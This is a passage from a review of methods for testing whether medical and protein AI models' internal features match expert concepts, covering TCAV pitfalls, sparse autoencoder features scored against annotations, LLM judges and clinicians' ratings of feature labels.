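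At level 2, the top concept was IRMA, a vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Only one of the datasets marked IRMA, in 159 images, so the IRMA direction is based on narrower data than the others. The model may also confuse levels 2 and 3, since its balanced accuracy across the five levels was only 62%.

### When the direction misses the concept

The person who chooses the examples names the CAV, but its direction depends on whatever distinguishes those examples from the counterexamples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues built a "CEO" direction from photographs of executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear pinstriped suits.

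In pathology, the hospital could easily be a confounder, like the suit. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) found that models' representations of tissue images cluster by hospital as well as by disease. Standardizing stain colors often doesn't remove the effect. If most of the cribriform examples came from one cancer center and the random patches from many hospitals, the classifier could do well by recognizing the center. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains models to represent the same tissue alike across scanners and stains. That should help, but it can't correct for other differences between the two sets of examples, such as patient age.

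Test images can make a concept seem important to a model that doesn't use it, even when the concept is labeled perfectly. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a model to classify skin lesions on images that never contained a microscope lens, so it can't have learned to rely on one. They then added a lens to a growing share of the melanoma images in the test set. As that share grew, a linear classifier attributed more importance to the lens, up to 12% of the total across 18 concepts and diagnoses. The CAV scores stayed high, although the correct score was zero. This is probably because the model represents melanoma well, and a classifier can find most of the lens images by looking for melanoma.

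Concepts that overlap in the model's training data cause a similar problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained a model to recognize striped triangles in computer-drawn images where only triangles were ever red. Color was irrelevant to the task, and the model correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Yet TCAV gave "red" a high score, because the directions for "red" and "triangle" were similar.

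They conclude that the model probably doesn't use color. It could still use red as evidence while classifying every image correctly, since red objects were always triangles, but TCAV can't show which explanation is right. They also find that directions for mutually exclusive concepts often point away from each other, so the "red" direction partly represented "not blue". A direction for Gleason pattern 4 may likewise partly represent "not pattern 3".

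The choice of layer also matters. In the same experiments, the direction for "cross" raised the score for solid red squares in one layer and lowered it in another, although the classifier was over 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently a concept raises or lowers a class score across layers. Complete disagreement was rare, but for 23% of the concept and class pairs in the shapes data, and 14% in a model of everyday photographs, at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite effect from the rest. They suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, so studies that report different layers could reach opposite conclusions.

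### The melanoma test

To see how these problems affect a medical study, Nicolson and colleagues followed the approach of an earlier paper on skin cancer. Their model distinguished melanoma from other lesions with an AUROC of 0.91. They took 12 clinical concepts from a collection of images in which experts had marked each concept, such as streaks or visible blood vessels, as regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues also hand-labeled images for three possible confounders, which were dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. They used 70 images per concept and 30 random draws of counterexamples.

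| Concepts and counterexamples | Accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV |
|---|---|
| Clinical concepts, random counterexamples | 50–65% |
| Clinical concepts, counterexamples marked "absent" | 60–75% |
| Possible confounders | 80–90% |

With random counterexamples, some of the clinical directions had accuracies close to the 50% that guessing would give. The artifacts were much easier to find than the signs that dermatologists use. Nicolson and colleagues attributed this to the artifacts being simpler. Seventy images may also be too few for subtle concepts, or the model may not represent them along a single direction.

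The TCAV scores nevertheless showed that irregular patterns raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and the result was similar across layers and for both kinds of counterexamples. Someone who saw only these scores could reasonably conclude that the model judges lesions much as a specialist does.

The directions for regular and irregular blood vessels should differ, but with "absent" images as counterexamples, the direction for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other. The cosine similarity was only 0.11, but its similarities to all the other directions were zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because both concepts had the same counterexamples, images without visible vessels, which would make both directions partly mean "vessels present". They concluded that neither set of clinical directions could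 give meaningful TCAV scores, so they did not interpret the scores.

The CAVs for the confounders were better, but their results were unclear. A ruler raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another, although the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than a percentage point. There was weak evidence that the model responds to dark corners. High accuracy is therefore necessary for a useful CAV, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the concept.

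### Checks and later evidence

Nicolson and colleagues recommend building CAVs in several layers and reporting whether they agree. They also recommend comparing the directions of related concepts with what an expert would expect, as they did for blood vessels. A third check is to map where in the image a direction is strongest. In their skin images, the direction for dark borders depended mainly on the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the direction more accurate, though the bias towards the top mostly remained.

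Innani, You and colleagues (2026) add two checks in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies of AI in pathology. One is to test each direction on examples from other hospitals and scanners, which would expose a direction that tracks the cancer center instead of the gland. The other is to include negative controls, which are concepts that shouldn't matter. If a pen mark scores as highly as cribriform glands, the cribriform score means little.

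They describe TCAV in pathology as still largely a research tool, partly because expert annotations are expensive and experts disagree. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* also finds that concept-based methods are rarely used in medical imaging, and suggests this may be because users must supply example sets.

Pathologists use different cut-offs for a "large" cribriform gland, so two of them could choose different images and get different directions for the same concept. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) offers a partial solution by building directions for quantities instead of yes-or-no categories, using breast tissue with outlined cell nuclei. A researcher could do the same with the number of holes in a gland, without needing a cut-off.

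Recent work in pathology suggests that concepts are most entangled where experts most need fine distinctions. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists annotated tissue images and computer-generated pictures of what a model associates with each tissue or cancer. The model's representations separated broad tissue types but overlapped more for finer categories, and the pathologists' annotations also varied more for cancers that look alike. A CAV for one of these finer categories would probably also detect similar ones.

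Describing a concept in words instead of images doesn't avoid the problem. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) used a model that matches tissue images with written phrases, and tested it on 200 concepts relevant to the kidney. The right phrase identified its concept fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.731, but an average of 83 other phrases also predicted it. Some of these phrases may describe features that occur alongside the concept, though the paper treats many of them as spurious.

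Outside pathology, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, tested a model that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. The TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in all 20 repetitions. However, every abnormal image in their test set contained a polyp and no normal image did, so any direction that tracked "abnormal" would have scored the same. Three of the five experienced gastroenterologists they surveyed liked the TCAV plots, while one found they contained too little information.

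Some newer methods change the calculation instead of the examples. ICON, which Rane and colleagues propose, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. In the microscope test, it attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. On simulated images with known answers, its errors at two internal layers were 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven alternatives, which included two kinds of CAV, had errors of 0.52 and 0.39.

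That is a clear improvement, but an error of 0.34 is still large. When concepts share variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. This works well when the other concept contributes nothing itself, but no calculation can separate two concepts that always appear together. Separating them requires images that show one without the other, and these may be rare in a hospital's archive.

### Testing known concepts and finding unknown ones

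A CAV can only test a concept that somebody thought to supply. In the endoscopy study, Storås and colleagues supplied two concepts, polyps and instruments, and found no significant effect for instruments. They also used a method that starts from the model's internal channels, and found that for normal images the model relied partly on a small green inset picture from a device that tracks the scope's position. The inset isn't a sign of health, and a gastroenterologist would be unlikely to list it as a concept. Once somebody had noticed it, collecting images with and without it for a CAV would be easy.

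Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are mainly useful when nobody can say in advance which concept answers the question, such as what makes people click on a headline, or which accidental cues a medical model has learned. For concepts that people can already name, they discuss two large evaluations in which simpler methods did at least as well. In one, across 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, classifiers that used SAE features didn't beat classifiers that used the model's original activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, beat the SAE.

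An SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the activations they came from. If a pathologist has good examples of cribriform glands, a direction found from those examples in the original activations is therefore likely to match the concept better than the nearest SAE feature. Using this direction also avoids the labeling errors that make SAE features hard to trust.

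Experts' existing records can sometimes supply the examples. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that trained coders had already labeled with diagnosis codes. They grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and looked for each chapter inside 11 language models. A linear classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models. The best single SAE feature for each chapter reached 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other, so one feature can come close to the classifier, at least for broad categories. They used the codes to find these features, so they did not need a language model to interpret them.

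The study also gives a reason to keep using SAEs for known concepts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues added a chapter's direction to a model's activations, a direction built from SAE features changed the model's answers more than the plain difference between averages did. They caution that a linear classifier shows what a model encodes, which the model may not use. The same caution applies to the accuracy of a CAV. *TPCAV*, which applies CAVs to models of the genome, treats a classifier's F1 as a sign that the model has captured a concept, and estimates whether the concept affects predictions with a separate calculation.

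These chapters are much broader than the concepts doctors work with. A doctor can't use a direction for circulatory disease to find out whether the model distinguishes cardiogenic shock from high blood pressure. Finer codes exist, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided them because models may not separate concepts at that level. They also used only the main code for each stay, since the other codes often include entries copied from earlier visits or added for billing.

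The two routes can complement each other. If an SAE suggests that a model responds to something unexpected, a clinician could collect examples and matched counterexamples and test this with a CAV. ICON can help check the clinician's list of concepts by reporting the share of a layer's variation that none of them explains. Rane and colleagues note that a large unexplained share could mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the model represents a listed concept in a way no single direction captures.

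## Comparing features with annotations experts have already made

Experts have annotated large amounts of data for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Curators record which parts of a protein bind metal, and radiologists write reports on scans. Researchers can use these records to measure directly how well a model's features match the concepts experts use.

Researchers make this comparison one concept at a time. To find a feature for pregnancy, for example, a researcher runs annotated trial documents through the model and its SAE and records how active each feature is on each document. The researcher then computes every feature's F1 against the experts' annotations and keeps the feature with the highest score. The result is that feature's F1 on annotated documents that weren't used to choose it. The comparison doesn't require labeling the feature, so a bad labeler can't affect it.

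### Picking the best of thousands

The second set of documents matters because an SAE has so many features that some will match the experts' labels by chance. Suppose experts have labeled 20 passages for a concept, and an SAE has 65,536 features unrelated to it, each active on a random half of the passages. About 84 of those features would match the experts' labels on at least 17 of the 20 passages, and there is a 73% chance that at least one would match on 19 or more. A researcher who stopped there would report a near-perfect match, but on 20 new passages the same feature would match the experts' labels on only about ten.

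A random direction can score above chance even on held-out data. A language model's activations carry a lot of information about the text, so a random direction will align slightly with some concepts. If it aligns with pregnancy in one half of the documents, it will probably do so in the other half too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best-aligned of 65,536 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with a given concept's direction, but that may be enough for an above-chance score if the concept affects the activations strongly. Researchers therefore also need to run the whole procedure on a dictionary of random directions, to see how high a score they can get just by having many directions to choose from.

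### Clinical trials

Shen did both checks with the Chia corpus, in which experts annotated the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials. Shen used 167 of its attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. A feature's value for a trial was its highest activity anywhere in the criteria. Shen chose the best feature for each attribute on half of the trials and scored it on the other half, then did the same with random directions and with the model's neurons.

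| | SAE features | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to choose from | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean F1 over 167 attributes | 0.399 | 0.221 | 0.137 |

The SAE detected about three times as many attributes as random directions did at the lower threshold and seven times as many at the stricter one, so it clearly learned something about these attributes that random directions lack. The comparison with neurons is less informative because there were one-sixteenth as many neurons to choose from.

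The count of 58 attributes is harder to interpret by itself because some of them could be common attributes that are easy to score well on. If an attribute appears in a share $p$ of trials, always answering yes gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds 0.5 whenever the attribute appears in more than a third of trials. Random directions benefit from common attributes in the same way, so the gap of 39 attributes is better evidence than either count.

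The other 109 attributes had no single feature with an F1 above 0.5. The model may not represent them, or it may represent them with several features. Shen also has very little data for choosing a feature when an attribute appears in only a few trials.

When Shen allowed only the 11,082 named features, 53 attributes still passed. But many of those names had failed the naming tests, and because the comparison uses only the features' activity, it can't show whether the feature that best matches "allergy" has a name about allergies. A person searching the list of names might miss that feature.

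The attributes are also fairly easy concepts. Whether a document mentions pregnancy depends largely on its words, while diagnosing cardiogenic shock requires weighing several findings against each other.

### Proteins

Biologists have annotated proteins in much more detail. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in these chains. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, and learned 10,240 features for each layer of 320 neurons. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. They used 25,000 proteins to choose features and another 25,000 to test them.

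The features were often much narrower than the annotations. One feature is active on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives on the 45 test-set proteins with this domain, but its recall was 0.011 because it missed all the other positions. Its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. By this measure, the feature's recall and F1 are both 1.

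This change is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a protein contains such a domain, but less helpful for finding where the domain begins and ends, since the feature marks only two positions. A high score in this study shows that a feature is a reliable marker of a concept, but the feature may cover very little of what a biologist would mark.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept with an F1 above 0.5, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in any layer met the same threshold, covering 15 concepts. Many concepts therefore matched several features. For example, three features matched a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptors. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998, while the other two (0.793 and 0.611) were also active on barrels in other proteins.

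For a baseline different from Shen's, Simon and Zou shuffled the protein model's weights and trained new SAEs on the result. These SAEs had hundreds of features for single types of amino acid but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the original SAEs' matches depend on what the protein model learned in training. The baseline doesn't show how many concepts 10,240 random directions in the trained model would have matched.

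Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, then had it predict the feature's highest activity in other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept barely predicted how well Claude could describe it. The correlation was 0.11, so one score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. A feature that matches none of the database's concepts can therefore be about as easy to describe as one that matches perfectly, and a good label is little evidence that biologists have a category for the feature.

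The correlation could be weakened just by the difference in what the scores measure, since the description score concerns how strongly a feature responds to a whole protein and the Swiss-Prot score concerns individual amino acids. Claude's descriptions also aren't independent of what curators had written, because Claude received the proteins' database entries, including free text that Simon and Zou couldn't use for F1.

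Expert annotations also have gaps. One feature is active on a single amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot recorded the pattern in every protein that strongly activated the feature except one, but another database, InterPro, lists it in that protein. A correct activation had therefore counted as a false positive in the F1 score. Simon and Zou describe only a few such cases, so it's hard to say how much missing annotations lower the scores overall.

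### What changes the number of matches

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) repeated the Swiss-Prot test on the smallest ESM-2 and on a version with 3 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of SAE on each, and the ranges below cover both.

| Type of concept | Number of concepts | Matched in the small model | Matched in the large model |
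|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 20–28% | 75–76% |
| Regions | 55 | 18–24% | 35–36% |
| Motifs | 37 | 5–8% | 14–16% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 13% | 33% |
| All concepts | 476 | 15–20% | 49% |

Model size mattered far more than the kind of SAE. If a concept has no matching feature, the model may not have learned it, in which case a better SAE won't help. The low figures for motifs, which are short patterns, suggest that even the large model's features match small structures poorly.

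The match rate also depends on how researchers run the test. Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in a small model, while Parsan and colleagues report 15% to 20% for the same model. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts, which probably explains part of the difference.

How strong a match must be to count matters even more. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) studied the same small model and counted a feature as annotated if its match was better than chance. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict where it is active from 44 measurements of the surrounding chain, mostly of its shape. They compared the classifier's score with the scores they got after shuffling the active positions within each protein 100 times,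 and corrected for testing thousands of features.

By this standard, Setlur and colleagues annotated 84% to 94% of features with local geometry in the three layers they report, and 42% to 68% with InterPro's labels for individual amino acids. These figures are well above Simon and Zou's 20%, but they warn that significance doesn't measure how well an annotation predicts a feature. A feature is active on about 1% of the amino acids in a protein, so a random guess scores around 0.01 on their scale, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.05 could be highly significant but useless for finding the feature's positions.

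A formula that combines 44 measurements isn't a category biologists use, either. The geometric results are more useful for dividing known categories, since geometry could distinguish features that share an InterPro label. The model may represent a category that has one name in biology as several shapes.

### Categories of hospital events

Annotations can also be too coarse. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, 92.2% of features in a middle layer drew more than half of their activity in the outpatient data from one broad category, such as laboratory tests, medications or diagnoses, and 61.9% drew more than 80%. Only 4.4% were confined to a single category, compared with 85.3% in the first layer, where many features responded to just one kind of event.

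A feature that is active on sodium, troponin and blood sugar results would count as perfectly coherent in this test because all three are laboratory tests, even though doctors don't group patients that way. A feature for heart attacks should be active on a raised troponin, the drugs used to treat a heart attack and the diagnosis code, so its activity would be spread over three categories. The measure can therefore give low scores to the features that come closest to the concepts doctors use.

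*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* gives examples of features that are narrower than an expert category or span more than one. One feature responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the drugs that keep ventilated patients sedated. It is coherent, and an intensive care doctor would recognize the combination, but the category "medications" doesn't capture the link to sedation. Another feature responds to high troponin, a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement, so it includes both tests and treatments. These examples are illustrations at best, because the paper chose them for their high concentration in one category and only 21% of features reappeared when the SAE was trained again from a different starting point.

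The 92.2% also depends on how common each category is. If laboratory tests made up 60% of all events, a randomly active feature would draw about 60% of its activity from them and would pass.

### A language model as the judge

Most hospitals have no detailed annotations, but they have reports. In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) used radiology reports to check the features of Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans. Merlin represents images and text in the same space, so they could label each feature with the medical term whose representation was closest to the feature's direction. This gives every feature a label, even if no term is close.

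For each scan, another model, MedGemma, compared the terms for the most active features with the radiologist's report. It marked a term as Aligned if the report supported it, Unaligned if the report contradicted it or gave it no support, and Uncertain if the report left it unclear whether the term applied. On one collection of scans, the median share of Aligned terms among the top 25 was about 0.30 to 0.35. On the other, it was below 0.1, and more than 0.8 were Unaligned.

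Haque and colleagues think the second collection did worse partly because its reports contain less detail. Radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings, and a term for something visible in the scan but missing from the report counts as Unaligned. Suppose 8 of 25 terms are Aligned, 15 are Unaligned and 2 are Uncertain, giving an Aligned score of 0.32. If five of the Unaligned terms describe findings the radiologist saw but left out, at least 13 of the 25 terms, or 0.52, are correct.

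The score can also be too high. It measures only how many of the model's terms the report supports, so a finding in the report that no feature picked up doesn't lower it. A term like "liver" would also fit many reports on the abdomen. Scoring 25 terms drawn at random from the vocabulary would show how much of the 0.30 to 0.35 comes from such terms, and the figure is hard to interpret without that comparison. MedGemma's scores hardly changed when Haque and colleagues varied the randomness of its output, but it could still be making the same mistakes as a judge every time.

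*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* did include a random baseline. Its method doesn't use an SAE. It uses a few phrases from a bank of 989 to describe what a classifier of tissue slides responds to, and GPT-5.2 turns those phrases into a short explanation. GPT-5.2 then compares the explanation with a pathologist-approved reference description of the cancer and marks which claims match. A program computes F1 from those marks.

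The prompt instructed the judge to be generous and accept both paraphrases and well-known clinical correlates of features in the reference. "High nuclear-cytoplasmic ratio", which describes the cells, therefore counted as a match for "high histologic grade", which is an overall assessment of the tumor. The same rule would match "chest drain" with "collapsed lung", although a radiologist needs to distinguish the two.

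Lenient matching raises the scores of both good and meaningless explanations. If an explanation makes eight claims about a cancer with six reference features, and three claims match three features exactly, its F1 is 0.43. If the judge also accepts two claims that are only associated with two other reference features, F1 rises to 0.71. For the same cancer, an eight-claim explanation with no exact match and one lucky association would go from 0 to 0.14.

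The random baseline measures this second effect. The researchers drew the same number of phrases as the real method used, but at random, and put them through the same writing and judging steps. The average F1 was 0.09, ranging from 0.02 for lobular breast cancer to 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer. The reference for the basal-like type mentions necrosis, frequent cell division and irregular nuclei, which are common in aggressive cancers, so a random list has a good chance of including a phrase that matches. The real method scored about the same on both types (0.54 and 0.52), but the score for the lobular type is much stronger evidence.

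A pathologist also graded 47 explanations from four versions of the method, and the grades had a correlation of 0.87 with the judge's. A correlation doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every score, and the pathologist's and judge's average grades did differ.

| Version of the method | Explanations | Pathologist's F1 | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to every phrase | 12 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
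| Improved similarity scores | 12 | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Few phrases, chosen for each small image | 12 | 0.260 | 0.235 |
| Few phrases, chosen for the whole slide | 11 | 0.437 | 0.516 |

The judge was clearly more generous than the pathologist only for the best version, so it scored that version 0.28 above the next, while the pathologist scored it 0.18 above. Perhaps a fairly good explanation contains more near misses for a lenient judge to accept. The comparison uses one pathologist and a few dozen explanations, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

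The order of the methods is more reliable than their scores. A separate test with much stricter instructions counted a phrase only if it was a direct and unambiguous feature of the cancer, and measured how high the method ranked such phrases. The best version scored 0.62 out of 1, and random phrases scored 0.07.

### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Most of these comparisons look for one feature per concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a mathematical account of when such a feature can exist. They treat a concept as the set $C$ of all inputs to which people would apply it, and one or more features as the set $\theta$ of inputs on which all of them are active. They then define three degrees of match:

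$$\text{detection: } \mu(C \setminus \theta) = 0 \qquad \text{separation: } C = \theta \text{ on the data} \qquad \text{approximation: } \nu(C \,\triangle\, \tilde{\theta}) \le \varepsilon$$

Detection means that the features are active on every case of the concept, though they may be active on other cases too. ($C \setminus \theta$ is the set of missed cases, and $\mu$ is its probability in the data.) Separation means that they are active on every case of the concept and no others. Approximation also covers activations that the data doesn't contain. There, $\tilde{\theta}$ is the region of possible activations in which the features are active, $C \triangle \tilde{\theta}$ contains both the missed cases and the false alarms, and their total weight $\nu$ can be at most $\varepsilon$.

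In a hypothetical hospital, a "shock" feature is active for every patient in shock, so it detects cardiogenic shock but doesn't separate it from other kinds. Suppose every past patient there with both shock and heart failure had cardiogenic shock. The "shock" and "heart failure" features together then separate the concept perfectly. But if a patient with long-standing heart failure develops septic shock, both features are active even though the shock isn't cardiogenic. The pair never approximated the concept, and no amount of held-out data from the same hospital would have revealed this.

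Geometry limits which concepts a feature can separate. In an SAE with the ReLU rule alone, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. One feature can separate a concept only if such a boundary can put all its cases on one side and all other cases on the other. If $D$ is the set of all other cases, the condition is

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}$ fills in the space between the points of a set, and the bar adds the set's edge. Several features together need only $\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$, because each can exclude a different group of other cases.

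Suppose a model represents blood sugar along a line from low to high. One feature can separate "high" from the rest. "Normal" lies in the middle, so it needs two features, one active above the lower limit and one active below the upper limit. "Abnormal" includes both ends but not the middle, so no combination of features that must all be active can separate it. A "low" feature and a "high" feature would together cover it, but only one of them would be active for each abnormal patient. These results don't carry over to TopK SAEs, where a feature can also be inactive because others have higher scores.

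In trained SAEs, combining features often improved the match with a concept. On a set of photographs, a single feature for the tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, while five ReLU features together reached 0.768. For 13 of 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant reviews, the best ReLU score came from several features. But when TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15. A test that allows only one feature per concept, like Shen's, may so understate what some SAEs represent.

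The correspondence also runs in both directions, and the two directions can disagree. Several features may be active on every picture of a tiger, while one of them is also active on every picture of a car. For a concept $A$, let $f(A)$ be the set of all features that are active on every case of $A$. For a set of features $M$, let $g(M)$ be the inputs on which all of them are active. The two are linked by the rule

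$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A)$$

Mapping a concept $C$ to its features and then back to inputs gives $g(f(C))$, the smallest set of inputs containing $C$ that the SAE can pick out this way. The match is exact only if this set equals $C$. If the same features cover both cardiogenic and septic shock, both concepts map back to the same larger set, so the SAE can't distinguish them this way.

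Zhang and colleagues tested how often this causes trouble on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They picked the best combination of features for each concept, then checked which concept best described that combination. When the returned set contained all of another concept, this was a different concept from the original at least 80% of the time. When the original concept instead lay inside another's set and its own set contained no other, this happened less than 5% of the time. The feature that best matches cardiogenic shock could therefore be better described as a feature for septic shock.

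They also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they considered the features active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and took the one with the narrowest coverage. That feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to mean something like "b near the start". A rule written for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55, so held-out data can make a match look better than it is if it contains too few difficult cases. In the first-letter test, only 0.3% of the concepts led to a feature that led back to the same concept. First letters are an unusual kind of concept, and medical ones may fare better.

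## Asking practitioners to judge the labels

Expert annotations can only test concepts that are already annotated, and most features match none of these concepts. Researchers can instead show the labels to practitioners, but few have done so. *MedSAE* (2025), which had a medical language model name the features of an image model, concludes that medical experts still need to check the names. *DECODE* had interpretability researchers judge the labels, and the radiologist who worked with Abdulaal and colleagues reviewed finished reports instead of individual labels.

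Practitioners can rate a label or use it to predict which cases activate the feature, and the two tasks test different things. Suppose a feature is labeled "acute kidney injury", and a kidney specialist sees ten patients who activate it strongly, all with rising creatinine. The specialist would probably rate the label highly, even if the feature is also active on patients who have been on dialysis for years. If the specialist instead had to predict from the label which new patients activate the feature, they would get the dialysis patients wrong.

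### Rating labels

Yeo and colleagues asked clinicians to rate labels for features from their SAE for intensive care data. Each feature is tied to a few of 135 measurements and treatments and to particular hours of a patient's first two days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the 479 of 1,280 features that were active in more than 1% of stays. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, then rated a random sample of 30 labels, stratified to cover different kinds of feature.

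| Rating | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 | Clinician 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, completely wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, related but misleading | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, vaguely correct | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4, mostly accurate | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 5, accurate and meaningful | 17 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 4.17 | 4.07 | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The averages look good, and because the sample was random, they tell us something about the other labels too. A stricter summary is that 16 of the 30 labels got at least a 4 from everyone. With only 30 labels, the share among all 479 could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 72%. (The appendix describes four raters but gives this count for "all three raters", so it may leave one of them out.)

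The clinicians agreed much less about individual labels. Yeo and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of clinicians. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are high, as it was for the clinicians in *DistressBench*, so the size of the disagreements is a useful second measure. Two clinicians differed by 0.77 points on average. Based on the table, that difference would have been about 0.97 if each clinician's ratings had been shuffled at random among the labels. The ratings therefore give only a little information about which labels are better.

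Six labels received a 2 from at least one rater. The table contains eight 2s, so at least four of these labels had only one objector. Some objections concerned the overly specific labels mentioned earlier, such as "Cardiogenic Shock". Others concerned labels for features associated with survival, where only some of the example patients got better. The lone objector to "Cardiogenic Shock" may well have been right, since the other three raters could have accepted a familiar diagnosis without checking whether the evidence ruled out the alternatives. Averaging the four ratings would hide that objection.

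### Plausible labels can be wrong

The clinicians saw the same material as Claude: the feature's three main variables, how strongly it was associated with death, and up to ten example stays. Their ratings therefore show whether a label is a reasonable reading of that material, but not whether it holds for patients outside the examples, who are nearly all of the patients the feature is active on. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the same problem about studies with members of the public.

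An ordinary SAE that Yeo and colleagues trained for comparison shows that a plausible label can be inaccurate. A language model labeled each feature from the records of the patients who activated it most. For one patient who died, the ten strongest features were all active on every patient in the data. Their labels contradicted each other, describing the same patient as having both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". Each label may describe its top patients quite well, so a clinician who saw only those patients could reasonably give it a 5. But a feature that is active on every patient can't distinguish stable patients from those in shock.

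Yeo and colleagues' own features are much more selective, but some include variables that a short label leaves out. The feature labeled "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" combines two measures of acid in the blood with a type of insulin. They suggest that the insulin may be there because diabetic patients were common among the severe cases. Another feature, for sustained normal temperature, also includes an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but the records contain so few entries for these that the feature effectively measures only temperature. A rater could give either label a 4 or a 5 and be right about the main variables.

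### How much the wording contributes

The same four clinicians also compared explanations of individual predictions. For each of 50 patients, a language model wrote two short explanations of why the predicted risk of death was high or low. One was based on the five most important features and their labels. The other was based on the 75 single measurements that mattered most according to integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. GPT-4o judged the same pairs.

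| Which account is better? | Clinicians' majority: features / measurements / tie | GPT-4o: features / measurements / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts instead of listing abnormalities | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Reflects what the model's analysis found | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians answered the first two questions without knowing which account was which. On the first, they clearly preferred the feature-based accounts but agreed poorly on individual patients, with a kappa of 0.04. Some of the disagreement came from how often each clinician called a tie. On the third question, one called 45 of 50 pairs a tie and another called none. When two clinicians both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same side 68% of the time, slightly more than the 64% or so expected by chance given that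 all four mostly favored the features.

If the feature-based accounts are better by about the same amount for every patient, the remaining differences between patients are mostly noise and kappa will be close to zero. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't undermine the 39 to 4 result.

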